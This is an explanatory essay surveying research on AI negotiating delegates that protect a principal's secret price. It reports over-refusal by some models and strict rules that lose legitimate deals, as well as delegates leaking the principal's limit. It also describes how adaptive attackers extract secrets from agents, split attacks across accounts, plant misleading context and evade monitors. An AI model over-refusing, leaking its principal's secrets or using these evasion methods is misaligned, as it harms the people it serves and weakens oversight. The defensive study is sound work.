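A filter can keep a seller's minimum price secret by refusing so much that the buyer gives up. Suppose the laptop's buyer would pay up to $640 and, if nothing leaks, will settle at $590. The seller's minimum is $540, so a $590 sale gives her a surplus of $50. She loses that entire surplus if the buyer learns her minimum and won't offer more, or if the filter's refusals drive the buyer away.

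If the delegate never sells below the reservation price, a lost sale costs the principal as much as the worst possible leak of that price. A stricter filter is worthwhile only if it saves more surplus from leaks than it loses in abandoned sales. This reasoning doesn't apply to a passport number or a diagnosis, because the harm from disclosing one can continue long after the sale.

### The price of one sentence

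SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which Liu introduced in *Faithful Delegates?*, makes it possible to compare both costs against the same counterpart. A script sets the counterpart's offers. The counterpart opens with a poor offer and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its cap, the best terms it would currently give, each time the delegate rejects an offer or proposes something else. It accepts any proposal within the cap. The cap rises if the delegate shares the right evidence, and again if the delegate successfully asks for a supervisor.

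The script also reacts to leaks. If the delegate states the principal's limit, the counterpart offers exactly that and never moves. If the delegate reveals a weakness such as a deadline, the counterpart concedes at most half of the surplus. From the fifth turn on, the counterpart walks away after two proposals in a row that are far outside what it could accept.

Liu measured surplus on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal that a faithful delegate could reach. The first delegates were simple programs, each of which played 1,435 scenarios:

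| Delegate | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: shares harmless evidence, asks for a supervisor, hides the limit | 82% | 0.70 |
| Careful, but states the limit | 60% | 0.00 |
| Concedes in 30% steps, shares no evidence | 18% | 0.10 |
| Concedes in 10% steps, shares no evidence | 10% | 0.07 |
| Never concedes | 3% | 0.02 |

One sentence eliminated the careful program's entire surplus. But the programs that kept the limit secret and shared no evidence earned only slightly more than the one that disclosed it. They also never asked for a supervisor, so the missing evidence may not explain the whole gap between them and the careful program. Still, a filter that blocked every receipt because it carries a name and a date would reduce a delegate's earnings towards those at the bottom of this table.

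Liu then tested the sentence on two small language models by adding it to the delegate's first message, where only the counterpart could see it. The cleanest comparison uses only scenarios that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the model had not disclosed the limit on its own. In these, the sentence cut the surplus by 0.30 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.32 for Qwen3.5-4B. Across all scenarios where a deal was possible, it also lowered the deal rate by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen.

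### Would a real counterpart use the secret?

Liu designed the script to be harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Evidence of this failure comes from *Used Car Salesbots?*, in which two copies of a model bargained over groceries and other cheap goods. The buyer and seller submitted simultaneous offers in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's.

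The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit or only the range it came from. The table shows the average percentage of the available surplus that each side received when it did not know the other's exact limit, over 80 negotiations per condition.

| Model | Buyer, limit private | Buyer, limit known to seller | Seller, limit private | Seller, limit known to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
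| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.7 | 70.1 | 47.3 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.0 | 66.1 | 51.0 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.0 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.4 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 64.3 |

In all ten comparisons, agents did better when the other side knew their limit, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. The informed side made less demanding opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because it knew a deal was possible and settled for one. The uninformed side opened with ambitious offers, often beyond what the other side could accept, and still got the better result.

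That weakness doesn't justify letting limits leak, because it seems easy to train away. The same researchers trained Qwen3-8B to earn as much as possible as a buyer. When the buyer knew the seller's limit but the seller didn't know the buyer's, training raised the buyer's share of the surplus by 34 or 37 percentage points, depending on the training method.

The rules of the bargaining matter too. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents alternate offers over a single item. With one offer and one response, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the surplus when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when both knew the exact limits. Grok 4.7 sellers who went first took 98.7% even when up to six messages were allowed. Both sides' limits were known in these tests, so they don't isolate a one-sided leak, but they show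 that some current models will take nearly all the surplus once they know the other side's limit. A principal who can't choose the counterpart's model would be wise to assume that a leaked limit will lose them some of the surplus.

### What a stricter delegate loses

Liu also tested Qwen3.5-9B with stricter instructions from PrincipalBench, Li and Shi's benchmark of loyalty to a principal. The seven rules require the delegate to treat the counterpart as an adversarial stranger, refuse without naming the subject of the refusal, and keep any fallback offer in reserve.

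| Instructions | Negotiations with a confidentiality breach | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 59% | 0.13 |
| Checklist of an agent's duties | 49% | 55% | 0.10 |
| PrincipalBench rules | 35% | 26% | 0.04 |

With the PrincipalBench rules, 19 fewer negotiations in every 100 had a breach, and 33 fewer ended in a deal. Some of the lost deals may have been bad, but the surplus fell by about two-thirds, so most of the change was a loss to the principal. This result comes from one small model, and a prompt is cruder than a disclosure tracker, which could in principle refuse only the replies that would lead to a breach. Other defences have shown smaller losses. Estimating the questioner's aims lowered performance on harmless inquiries by up to 13 points in Patil and colleagues' tests, and Rani's noisy offers cut the deal rate from 97.0% to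 90.4%.

A delegate can hide its limit without losing deals if it keeps making offers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, with both sides' limits private. The model that won the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far from its limit and then conceded gradually. The most accommodating model, when buying, won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Five models are too few to establish that the strategy caused the results, but the results don't suggest that a firm delegate has to lose deals.

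Some sales that would benefit both sides will fail even with the best delegate and no filter. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private, no voluntary, self-financing bargaining procedure can in general guarantee every such sale. So a developer should compare a filter's deal rate with the same delegate's rate without a filter, rather than with 100%.

### Is the tradeoff unavoidable?

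Li and Shi scored 13 models on how often they leaked a private fact and how often they refused a legitimate request. Nine models leaked in 12% of conversations and wrongly refused in 14%. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B as the safest, because they leaked in only 3%, but they wrongly refused in 67%. On new scenarios, these three leaked in 1% and wrongly refused in 82%.

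Li and Shi then tried to reduce both failures at once. They trained 8-billion-parameter models to imitate a more careful model, repeated the training several times, tried reinforcement learning with different rewards, and used about four times as much training data. Each attempt either traded one failure for the other or made things worse. They conclude that the tradeoff is probably structural, meaning that models can reduce one failure only by increasing the other.

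Zheng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with POLAR-Bench, which scores privacy as the percentage of protected facts withheld and utility as the percentage of required facts shared. GLM-5.1 averaged 94.6 across the two, so it scored at least 89 on each. GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V3.1 also did well on both. Llama-3.3-70B withheld 98% of the protected facts but shared only 75% of the required ones.

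Adding a check also reduced utility little or not at all in these tests. PrivacyChecker, which has a model check whether each piece of information should go to the recipient, raised Ministral-3-3B's privacy score from 48 to 76 and lowered its utility from 82 to 80. Two other models gained 6 and 10 points of privacy with no loss of utility. All three had been leaking heavily, so there were many easy leaks to catch.

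Li and Shi's attempts to cross the frontier used small models, which may explain part of the disagreement. POLAR-Bench also sets an easier task than haggling. None of its facts are both required and protected, so a good enough model can share every required fact without revealing a protected one. In haggling, a delegate's reservation price has to influence nearly every offer it makes. POLAR-Bench also scores privacy by searching the transcript for the protected values, so it misses replies that only narrow down what those values could be. Its high scores are good evidence that a delegate can withhold an account number and still be useful, but little evidence about whether it can protect a reservation price.

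A model's place on the frontier may also change in other settings. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the three models that refused too much in Li and Shi's tests. In Liu's negotiations, it closed 74% of its deals and stated the principal's limit in 33% of the scenarios. A developer would have to measure both excessive refusal and disclosure in the kind of negotiation the delegate will conduct.

### When both sides hide what matters

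Silence can also reduce the value of deals that go through. Suppose the laptop's buyer and seller have a provisional deal at $590, with collection at the end of the month. The seller is clearing out her flat, so collection this week would be worth $60 to her. She also has a docking station worth $10 to her. The buyer would pay up to $10 to avoid a trip this week, but values the dock at $50.

| Terms | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
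|---|---|---|---|
| End of the month, no dock | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| This week, no dock | $60 | −$10 | $50 |
| End of the month, with dock | −$10 | $50 | $40 |
| This week, with dock | $50 | $40 | $90 |

The last row is better for both sides than the provisional deal in the first row. But the seller's delegate doesn't ask for early collection, because that would suggest a deadline, and the buyer's doesn't ask about the dock, because that would show interest. They keep the provisional deal and miss out on a combined $90. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) explains that this is common because both sides share the gains from a disclosure, while only the side that discloses risks exploitation.

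The delegate could fix this by revealing only that quick collection matters more to the seller than keeping the dock. That statement contains no figure or date, and it gives the buyer one bit of information if the buyer had thought either ranking equally likely. A strict tracker might still block it, since a seller in a hurry is more likely to accept a low price.

Erdogan and colleagues tested how much detail about the other side helps. Their agents traded two goods, and each agent placed a higher value on the good the other had plenty of. Some agents knew only their own values. Others also knew which good the other side preferred, and a third group knew the other side's exact values. In one example, which the researchers chose as an illustration, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and got half of the possible joint gain. When they knew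 each other's preferences, they swapped two for two and got all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent demanded two units for one, and the joint gain fell to 75% of what was possible.

Over 90 such markets, whether rankings or exact values worked better depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible joint gain with rankings and 90.8% with exact values, while Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1% with rankings and 85.6% with exact values. In the markets that gave the second agent more room to exploit the first, exact values more than doubled how often GPT-6 Sol's agents made counter-offers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. With ten goods to trade instead of two, exact values beat rankings for nine of the ten models, probably because the agents had far more exchanges to compare.

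Agents can learn some of what they don't know at the start by talking to each other. In a comparison using only six markets, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's joint gain by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with only their own values, and by 2.8 points when they started with full information. Part of the larger increase presumably came from agents telling each other what they wanted, which a filter could prevent, though longer conversations also allowed more offers. In the main experiments, the researchers supplied accurate information, so the agents didn't have to judge whether the other side was lying.

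Yang and Nyarko found that people leave similar value unclaimed. They recruited 344 participants to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. For half of the pairs, GPT-4.1 followed up after the deal by interviewing each party in private about what else they wanted and proposing a revised agreement. The revision replaced the original deal only if both parties accepted it.

Both parties accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs (86.7%). The new price matched the old one in 73 pairs, so the improvements came from other terms, such as payment timing and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements included any such term. Participants rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 among those who had kept their first agreement. The pairs without an interview got no comparable attention, so some of the difference may come from being listened to. Yang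 and Nyarko measured satisfaction rather than money, so we can't tell how much value the pairs had been missing.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Even a small error rate adds up over a negotiation. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, about 33% of negotiations with 20 such replies will contain at least one wrongful block. But a filter that mistakes a remark about the weekend for a deadline will probably repeat the mistake, so fewer negotiations would be affected, but each would have several wrongful blocks.

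Filters that try to detect an extracting counterpart can also raise mostly false alarms when most counterparts are harmless. Suppose 1 in 100 counterparts is trying to extract a secret, and the filter detects 95% of these but also flags 10% of the rest. That 10% is the highest false alarm rate that Das and Fioretto measured for NeuroFilter on insurance calls. In 10,000 negotiations, the filter would flag 95 of the 100 extracting counterparts and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its 1,085 alarms would be correct.

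Whether to act on such an alarm depends on what the response costs. Say that a fraction *p* of the alarms are correct, and that an extracting buyer who gets an answer will take the seller's whole surplus. If the delegate ignores the alarm and answers, the seller keeps her surplus in a fraction 1 − *p* of the flagged negotiations. If it withholds the answer and this loses the sale with probability *q*, she keeps her surplus in a fraction 1 − *q*. Withholding is therefore worthwhile only if

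*q* < *p*

With *p* at 9%, the delegate should withhold the answer only if doing so would drive away fewer than 9% of flagged buyers. If a leak costs half the surplus instead of all of it, the threshold drops to about 4%. If disclosing a secret would cost far more than the sale is worth, the delegate should be much more cautious, even when most alarms are false.

Lowering the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would make 49% of the alarms correct. A larger share of alarms would also be correct if more counterparts were trying to extract secrets. If half of them were, about 90% of the alarms would be correct even at the original error rates. The share of counterparts doing this in haggling is hard to estimate because nearly every buyer would like to know the seller's minimum, so a developer must first decide how much probing counts as extraction.

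### Responses milder than refusal

Since the case for withholding depends on how many buyers leave, a developer can also look for responses that fewer buyers would mind. One is a coarser answer, such as a ranking of what the principal cares about, or one of the price bands described earlier. There is less room for this when negotiating a single price, and Erdogan and colleagues found that coarser information led to fewer but more even deals. In negotiations limited to four messages, copies of GPT-5.1 that knew only that a profitable price existed reached a deal 70% of the time, compared with 93.3% for copies that knew the exact limits. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 gives one side everything, the average deal scored 0.84 with the coarse information and 0.24 with the exact limits.

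Another is to wait until the price is final, when a buyer can no longer use the seller's deadline to push it down. Yang and Nyarko describe a procurement experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best for a project. Only 42% of bidders recommended that location when asked before the auction, compared with 94% of winners asked after the auction had fixed the price. A tracker could copy this by listing the stage at which each secret stops being useful to the counterpart. For the laptop, the seller's collection date could be shared once both sides have committed to $590. Her minimum would have to stay secret for longer if she might sell to the same buyer again.

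In Liu's benchmark, the delegate can also consult its principal through a private channel, but each question uses one of its ten turns. Each principal sets two thresholds. The delegate may accept any offer better than the first without asking, needs approval for offers between the two, and must never accept one worse than the second. Depending on the model, delegates accepted an offer or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. Ordinary code that checked binding steps cut these breaches from 12% to 2% for Qwen3.5-9B, while the deal rate fell only from 59% to 54%. The code didn't read the messages, so it didn't prevent leaks.

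Liu's simulated principals answer at once and always correctly. A real seller may be asleep when the question comes, and the buyer could infer from the delay that the last offer was close to her limit. At the error rates above, she would also get about 11 alarms for every real extraction attempt, and might start approving everything. It would make sense to ask her only about the few disclosures that could do lasting harm.

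Some wrongful refusals happen simply because the delegate mistakes its principal for the counterpart. Li and Shi's strict rules made Claude refuse harmless requests from its own principal, such as help drafting a self-review, in 9 of 12 test conversations. Adding to each message a line that identified the reader as the principal or a third party reduced this to 3 of 12 without making leaks more likely. A tracker that keeps a separate record for each recipient already has this information.

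A trusted intermediary can use secrets that neither side would tell the other. Yang and Nyarko's experiment included interviews, and Erdogan and colleagues tested a version with software agents, in which a third copy of the model proposed a trade and both sides privately accepted or rejected it. When the mediator knew everyone's exact values, all four models came close to the maximum joint gain. In direct negotiation over the same 30 markets, the agents did worse with exact values than with rankings. But when the mediator had only rankings or less, the agents did better by negotiating directly, so an intermediary is useful mainly to people willing to confide in it.

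Using an intermediary requires both sides to agree on one, and it puts both sides' secrets in one place. The intermediary's proposals can also reveal secrets. If it suggests collection this week in exchange for the dock, the buyer can guess that the seller is in a hurry. In Yang and Nyarko's design, the damage is small because the parties have already agreed on a price that neither can reopen alone. An intermediary used before the price is agreed would need its own disclosure tracker, with a separate record of what each side could infer from its proposals.

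## How do counterparts adapt to a filter that remembers?

A counterpart that can't get a secret past a disclosure tracker directly may try to make one of the tracker's assumptions false. It has at least five ways to do so:

| What the counterpart does | Assumption it strains |
|---|---|
| Keeps the leakage at each step small | Leaks below the threshold don't matter |
| Looks for information outside the answers | The tracker counts everything the counterpart can observe |
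| Spreads questions over sessions or identities | One record covers everything one counterpart has heard |
| Fills the history with misleading context | What the filter reads in the conversation is true |
| Uses up the budget on harmless-looking requests | Whoever asks questions wants a deal |

A developer can resist each of these, but usually only by letting the delegate say less or by turning some honest buyers away.

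### When both sides learn

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) simulated attacks and defences that improved against each other. One agent held private facts about a person, and another tried to get them through email or messaging. A stronger model read transcripts of past attempts and rewrote the attacker's instructions while the defender's stayed fixed, then did the same for the defender.

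The study measured leak velocity, or how early the defender reveals its secrets. It is 100% if the defender reveals them all in its first action, lower if they come out later, and 0% if they never do.

| Attacker | Defender | Leak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | General instruction to protect privacy | 3.4% |
| Improved once | General instruction to protect privacy | 76.0% |
| Improved once | Rule that requires the person's consent | 2.5% |
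| Improved twice | Rule that requires the person's consent | 42.2% |
| Improved twice | Fixed procedure that verifies identity | 7.1% |

The last defence is a state machine, a procedure with fixed stages and conditions for moving between them. The agent checks who sent a request, asks the person concerned for permission, and waits for a reply from that person's own account. Further searching found no attack that worked better against it, and repeating the last round of improvements to both sides produced a similar procedure. On 100 new scenarios, the defence held leak velocity to 4.9%.

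Zhang and Yang also had a model write a thorough defence without any search. Its leak velocity was 1.4% against direct requests and 46.3% once the attacker had adapted to it, so the low figure for direct requests was a poor measure of its strength.

The state machine made the agent much less useful at first. When the other side only wanted to chat, 31.2% of the agent's actions were helpful, compared with 93.4% under the original instruction. Adding one sentence that told the agent to deal promptly with messages unrelated to the secrets raised this to 96.2% without increasing leaks. That fix may not help a negotiator much, because nearly every message about a price is related to the secret. Also, nobody in the simulations ever gave consent, so refusing was always right.

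The defence also worked much better against the attacks it had already faced than against new ones. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested it against three new attacks that disguised the request or moved the disclosure somewhere the procedure didn't check. The defence leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the secret items under the attacks from Zhang and Yang's search, but 43.8% to 75.6% under the new ones. The simpler consent rule leaked less than the state machine under all three new attacks. Shim and colleagues attribute the leaks to the language model deciding whether the procedure applies based on text that the attacker helped to write.

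### Leaks too small to flag

A counterpart can keep the leak from each reply below the level that triggers an alarm. A running total that never resets guards against this, because many small leaks eventually use up the same allowance as one large leak. Both the exact belief tracker and a budget that counts possible replies keep such a total, but with either one, some later questions go unanswered.

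A learned estimate of leakage is weaker. Suppose the laptop's tracker allows 2 bits in total and its estimator misses 0.1 bits per reply. After 20 replies, the buyer could have learned 2 bits that the tracker never recorded. Some of the errors might cancel out with an ordinary buyer, but one who can practise on a copy of the estimator will choose the questions whose leakage it underestimates.

If the developer knows that the estimator never misses more than 0.1 bits per reply, adding 0.1 bits to every charge restores the limit. The talks then end after at most 20 replies, even if all of them are harmless. RootGuard avoids this problem by storing one blurred answer, so repeated questions don't reduce the attacker's error. However, this method works poorly for a reservation price.

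The counterpart can also learn how the filter behaves. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) treats an adaptive attack as a learning process and proposes limiting how much the attacker learns about the system from each interaction. Limiting this learning matters most for filters that depend on a hidden threshold or a hidden list of warning signs. The exact tracker's limit holds even if the buyer knows the threshold and can predict every refusal.

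### Information the tracker does not count

Once a counterpart stops getting answers, it has more reason to study wording, delays and actions outside the chat. FlowSeal, a defence built by Shim and colleagues, covers more of these channels. It runs as ordinary code between the agent and its tools, so every message, edit or shared file must pass through it. The code records which private items the agent has read. A separate model then sees only those items and the proposed output, and decides whether the output reveals any of them. This check still runs if an attacker misleads the agent.

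FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of secret items under any of eight attacks. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%, and took 37% longer than an agent with no defence. Its larger drawback was that when the person was willing to share, its agent delivered the information only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences, mainly because it asked for permission less often.

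These leak rates may be too low, because Shim and colleagues designed their new attacks to exploit weaknesses in the earlier defences, not in FlowSeal. They also acknowledge that someone could split a fact over several outputs that each look harmless. Like any per-message check, FlowSeal's content check can miss a fact split this way, so a negotiating delegate would still need a disclosure tracker.

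SICC offers a stronger defence against leaks through wording because it fixes the form of each message independently of the secret. In Xu and colleagues' test with four rounds of follow-up questions, the messages improved the attacker's accuracy by 16 to 49 percentage points under six defences that redact, rewrite or advise on content, but didn't improve it under SICC. With SICC, the developer has to decide in advance which facts each recipient may have, and a person may have to handle requests that fit no approved form. SICC's proof doesn't cover how long the delegate takes to send a message.

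### Several sessions, several buyers

A tracker that keeps one record per buyer has to recognise each buyer. If it can't, the safest design is a single record for everyone, which treats all buyers as if they shared their answers.

In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this choice for a planned web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their adverts led to sales. The browser keeps a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that one advertiser can learn more than its own budget allows even if nobody colludes, because other advertisers' results affect which adverts people see, and therefore the data. They also prove that adding a shared limit on top of the separate budgets creates a new leak.

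The laptop sale shows how the second problem arises. Suppose all buyers share a budget of 2 bits. Ana asks whether the seller would take less than $560, and asks another yes-or-no question only if the answer is yes. Ben then asks one question. If Ana heard "no", 1 bit is left and the delegate answers him. If she heard "yes", the budget has run out and he gets the fixed notice. If Ben knows Ana's habits, he can infer from the notice that the minimum is below $560. His question had three possible outcomes, but the tracker's accounting covered only two.

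The shared 2-bit budget still limits the group, because Ana and Ben together can see at most four different histories. The developer can therefore promise a limit on what all buyers learn together, but not a smaller limit for each buyer.

Another approach is to detect accounts that are working together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for cyberattacks split into innocent-looking tasks and given to AI agents through separate accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group as a whole looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its transcripts together.

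With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 75.0% and wrongly refused 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the first monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the second caught 55%. Both wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, or about 400 in a stream of 27,200.

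This monitor looks for harmful intent, and haggling shows much less of it. Two accounts that both ask for a laptop's lowest price look like any two buyers, so grouping accounts by similarity would put all the buyers together. The method may work better for a company whose delegates handle thousands of sales. Brown and colleagues found that attackers reused variants of the same approach across accounts, and someone probing many of a company's delegates would probably do the same. The slow step affected only about 1% of requests, so it would also be practical for such a company.

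### A misleading history

A filter that reads the conversation also reads whatever the counterpart writes in it, including false claims of permission. Such claims caused much of the damage in Zhang and Yang's simulations. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor caught 528 (82%) of the 644 sessions in which people planted text to mislead it.

The exact tracker avoids this problem because it updates its table only after the delegate acts. The principal should send the tracker permission to disclose more through a channel the counterpart can't write to, which takes the principal some time.

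Ignoring the counterpart's claims can leave the tracker's table out of date when those claims are true. For example, a buyer might say that a neighbour has already told them the seller would go below $560. A cautious developer could let such a claim make the tracker stricter but never more lenient, but a buyer could then halt the talks by claiming to know a great deal.

### Talks that stall

A counterpart can also halt the talks by using up the disclosure budget. A rival buyer might do this to the laptop's seller so that nobody else gets an answer.

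In the web standard, one visit to a malicious site could be enough to exhaust the shared budget. The site sends the visitor's browser through a series of web domains that the attacker owns, and each uses some of the budget until none is left for honest advertisers. Tholoniat and colleagues explain why some obvious remedies fail. A limit on the number of requests also blocks the many requests that reveal nothing, and a patient attacker can drain the budget slowly enough to stay under an hourly limit on its use.

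Big Bird instead ties use of the budget to a real person's actions, such as visiting a page or clicking. It limits how much of the budget each site can use and how many new domains can start using it after one action (the suggested limit is two or three). An attacker then gains little from adding fake domains without real visitors. The draft standard has adopted this design, which protects only honest sites that don't do business with malicious ones.

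A seller's delegate could require buyers to confirm their identity or pay a refundable deposit before it answers their questions. Some casual buyers would go elsewhere.

The delegate can also reserve part of the budget for closing the sale. Earlier, a buyer used up a 2-bit budget by asking about $400 and $420, and the delegate then couldn't accept $650. If the developer reserves 1 bit for a binding offer, the delegate answers the question about $400, declines the one about $420, and can still accept $650. The offer has to be binding, because otherwise the buyer could use it as another question. An honest buyer gets one fewer answer, and a single low bid can end the talks.

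### Guarantees and detectors

Some of these designs limit what the counterpart can learn from any sequence of questions. They include the exact tracker, the budget that counts replies, RootGuard's stored answer and SICC. Clever questions can't get past such a limit, so the counterpart has to find a false assumption behind it, such as a wrong prior, an uncounted channel or an unrecognised second account. The developer can list these assumptions and check them before the negotiation starts. Even when they hold, the limit can be too loose to matter, as it was for Rani's noisy offers.

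A detector learns from examples what an attempt to extract a secret looks like, and its measured accuracy applies to attempts that resemble those examples. NeuroFilter, Brown and colleagues' monitor, and a language model told to watch for suspicious questions are all detectors in this sense.

More training improves a detector but doesn't guarantee that it will stop an attack. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that advises an agent at each step and learns from its own failures. This defence is one of the six that Xu and colleagues' four-round attacker got past, with a gain of 16 points. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) broke 12 published defences against other kinds of attack on language models, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of them in the original reports.

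Detectors remain useful for secrets that nobody can turn into a list of possible values, such as a seller's eagerness. When the secret is a price, a developer could enforce a hard limit and use a detector only to decide when to involve the principal.

### What a fair test requires

The attacker in a test should know how the defence works. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) traces this rule to work by Tramèr and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Knowing the defence can make an attacker much more successful. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attempts to infer the training data of a tokenizer, the part of a language model that splits text into pieces. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one defence cut an unprepared attacker's score to 0.548,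 but an attacker who adapted to it reached 0.694.

The attacker should also be able to retrain, since an observer trained on ordinary offers, like most of Rani's, may do worse than one trained on the noisy offers it will face. Real counterparts differ in what they can see, so it helps to test more than one type of attacker. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports results for an attacker that sees only the replies and for an idealised one that serves as an upper bound.

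A result should also state how many turns the attacker had, because a detector that holds for four turns may not hold for 100. Xu and colleagues' attacker had four rounds, while CMPL's adaptive questioner had up to 100 turns. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) states such limits clearly. It pairs a proved boundary with an adaptive test on 30 scenarios, gives the attacker's budget in each, and reports results for several levels of attacker knowledge. For a disclosure tracker, the stated limits should include the number of sessions and accounts.

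False positives and the detection rate have to be measured at the same setting. Otherwise, a developer could report few leaks at a strict threshold and few false alarms at a loose one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts by letting each flag at most 10% of harmless conversations and counting the attacks it catches.

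They also score timing, crediting a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. For harmful tasks split into pieces, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the tasks together caught 95.6% of attacks, but only 16.6% at the right time. Most of its other alarms came too early. Judging the agent's latest action instead caught 94.3% of attacks, and 43.3% at the right time.

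The benchmark also includes "refusal twins", copies of a harmful conversation in which the agent refuses at some point. When the agent refused from the first harmful step, monitors based on most of the models tested still flagged 28% to 48% of the twins.

Pramod and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, study misuse, where the monitor looks for harm. Both measures would work for secrets with some changes. The alarm would need to come before the reply that takes the counterpart past the limit, because a buyer can't unlearn a price, but not so early that it loses the sale. A refusal twin would be a conversation in which the buyer pushes hard and the delegate reveals nothing. The 10% allowance is too high for haggling, where most alarms at that rate could be false.

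The benchmark's transcripts are fixed, so attackers can't adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues state that a good score therefore doesn't show robustness to an intentional adversary. Brown and colleagues came closer to testing this. Six people attacked successive versions of their monitor for two months, with full knowledge of the design and a live view of its scores. They found that rewording could scatter related requests over several groups, and that ambiguous cases stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to reduce both problems, but the false positive rates they report come from simulated traffic, not from this exercise.

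A developer who can't test a defence against an adaptive attack can at least disclose that. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers that know the defence, and names the one defence that wasn't tested with an adaptive attack because of limited resources. For the laptop's tracker, a fair report might describe a buyer who has the source code, can practise on a copy, and may use three accounts with 20 turns each. It would then state, at one fixed threshold, how often that buyer discovers the minimum price and how often an honest buyer is refused an answer or loses the sale.
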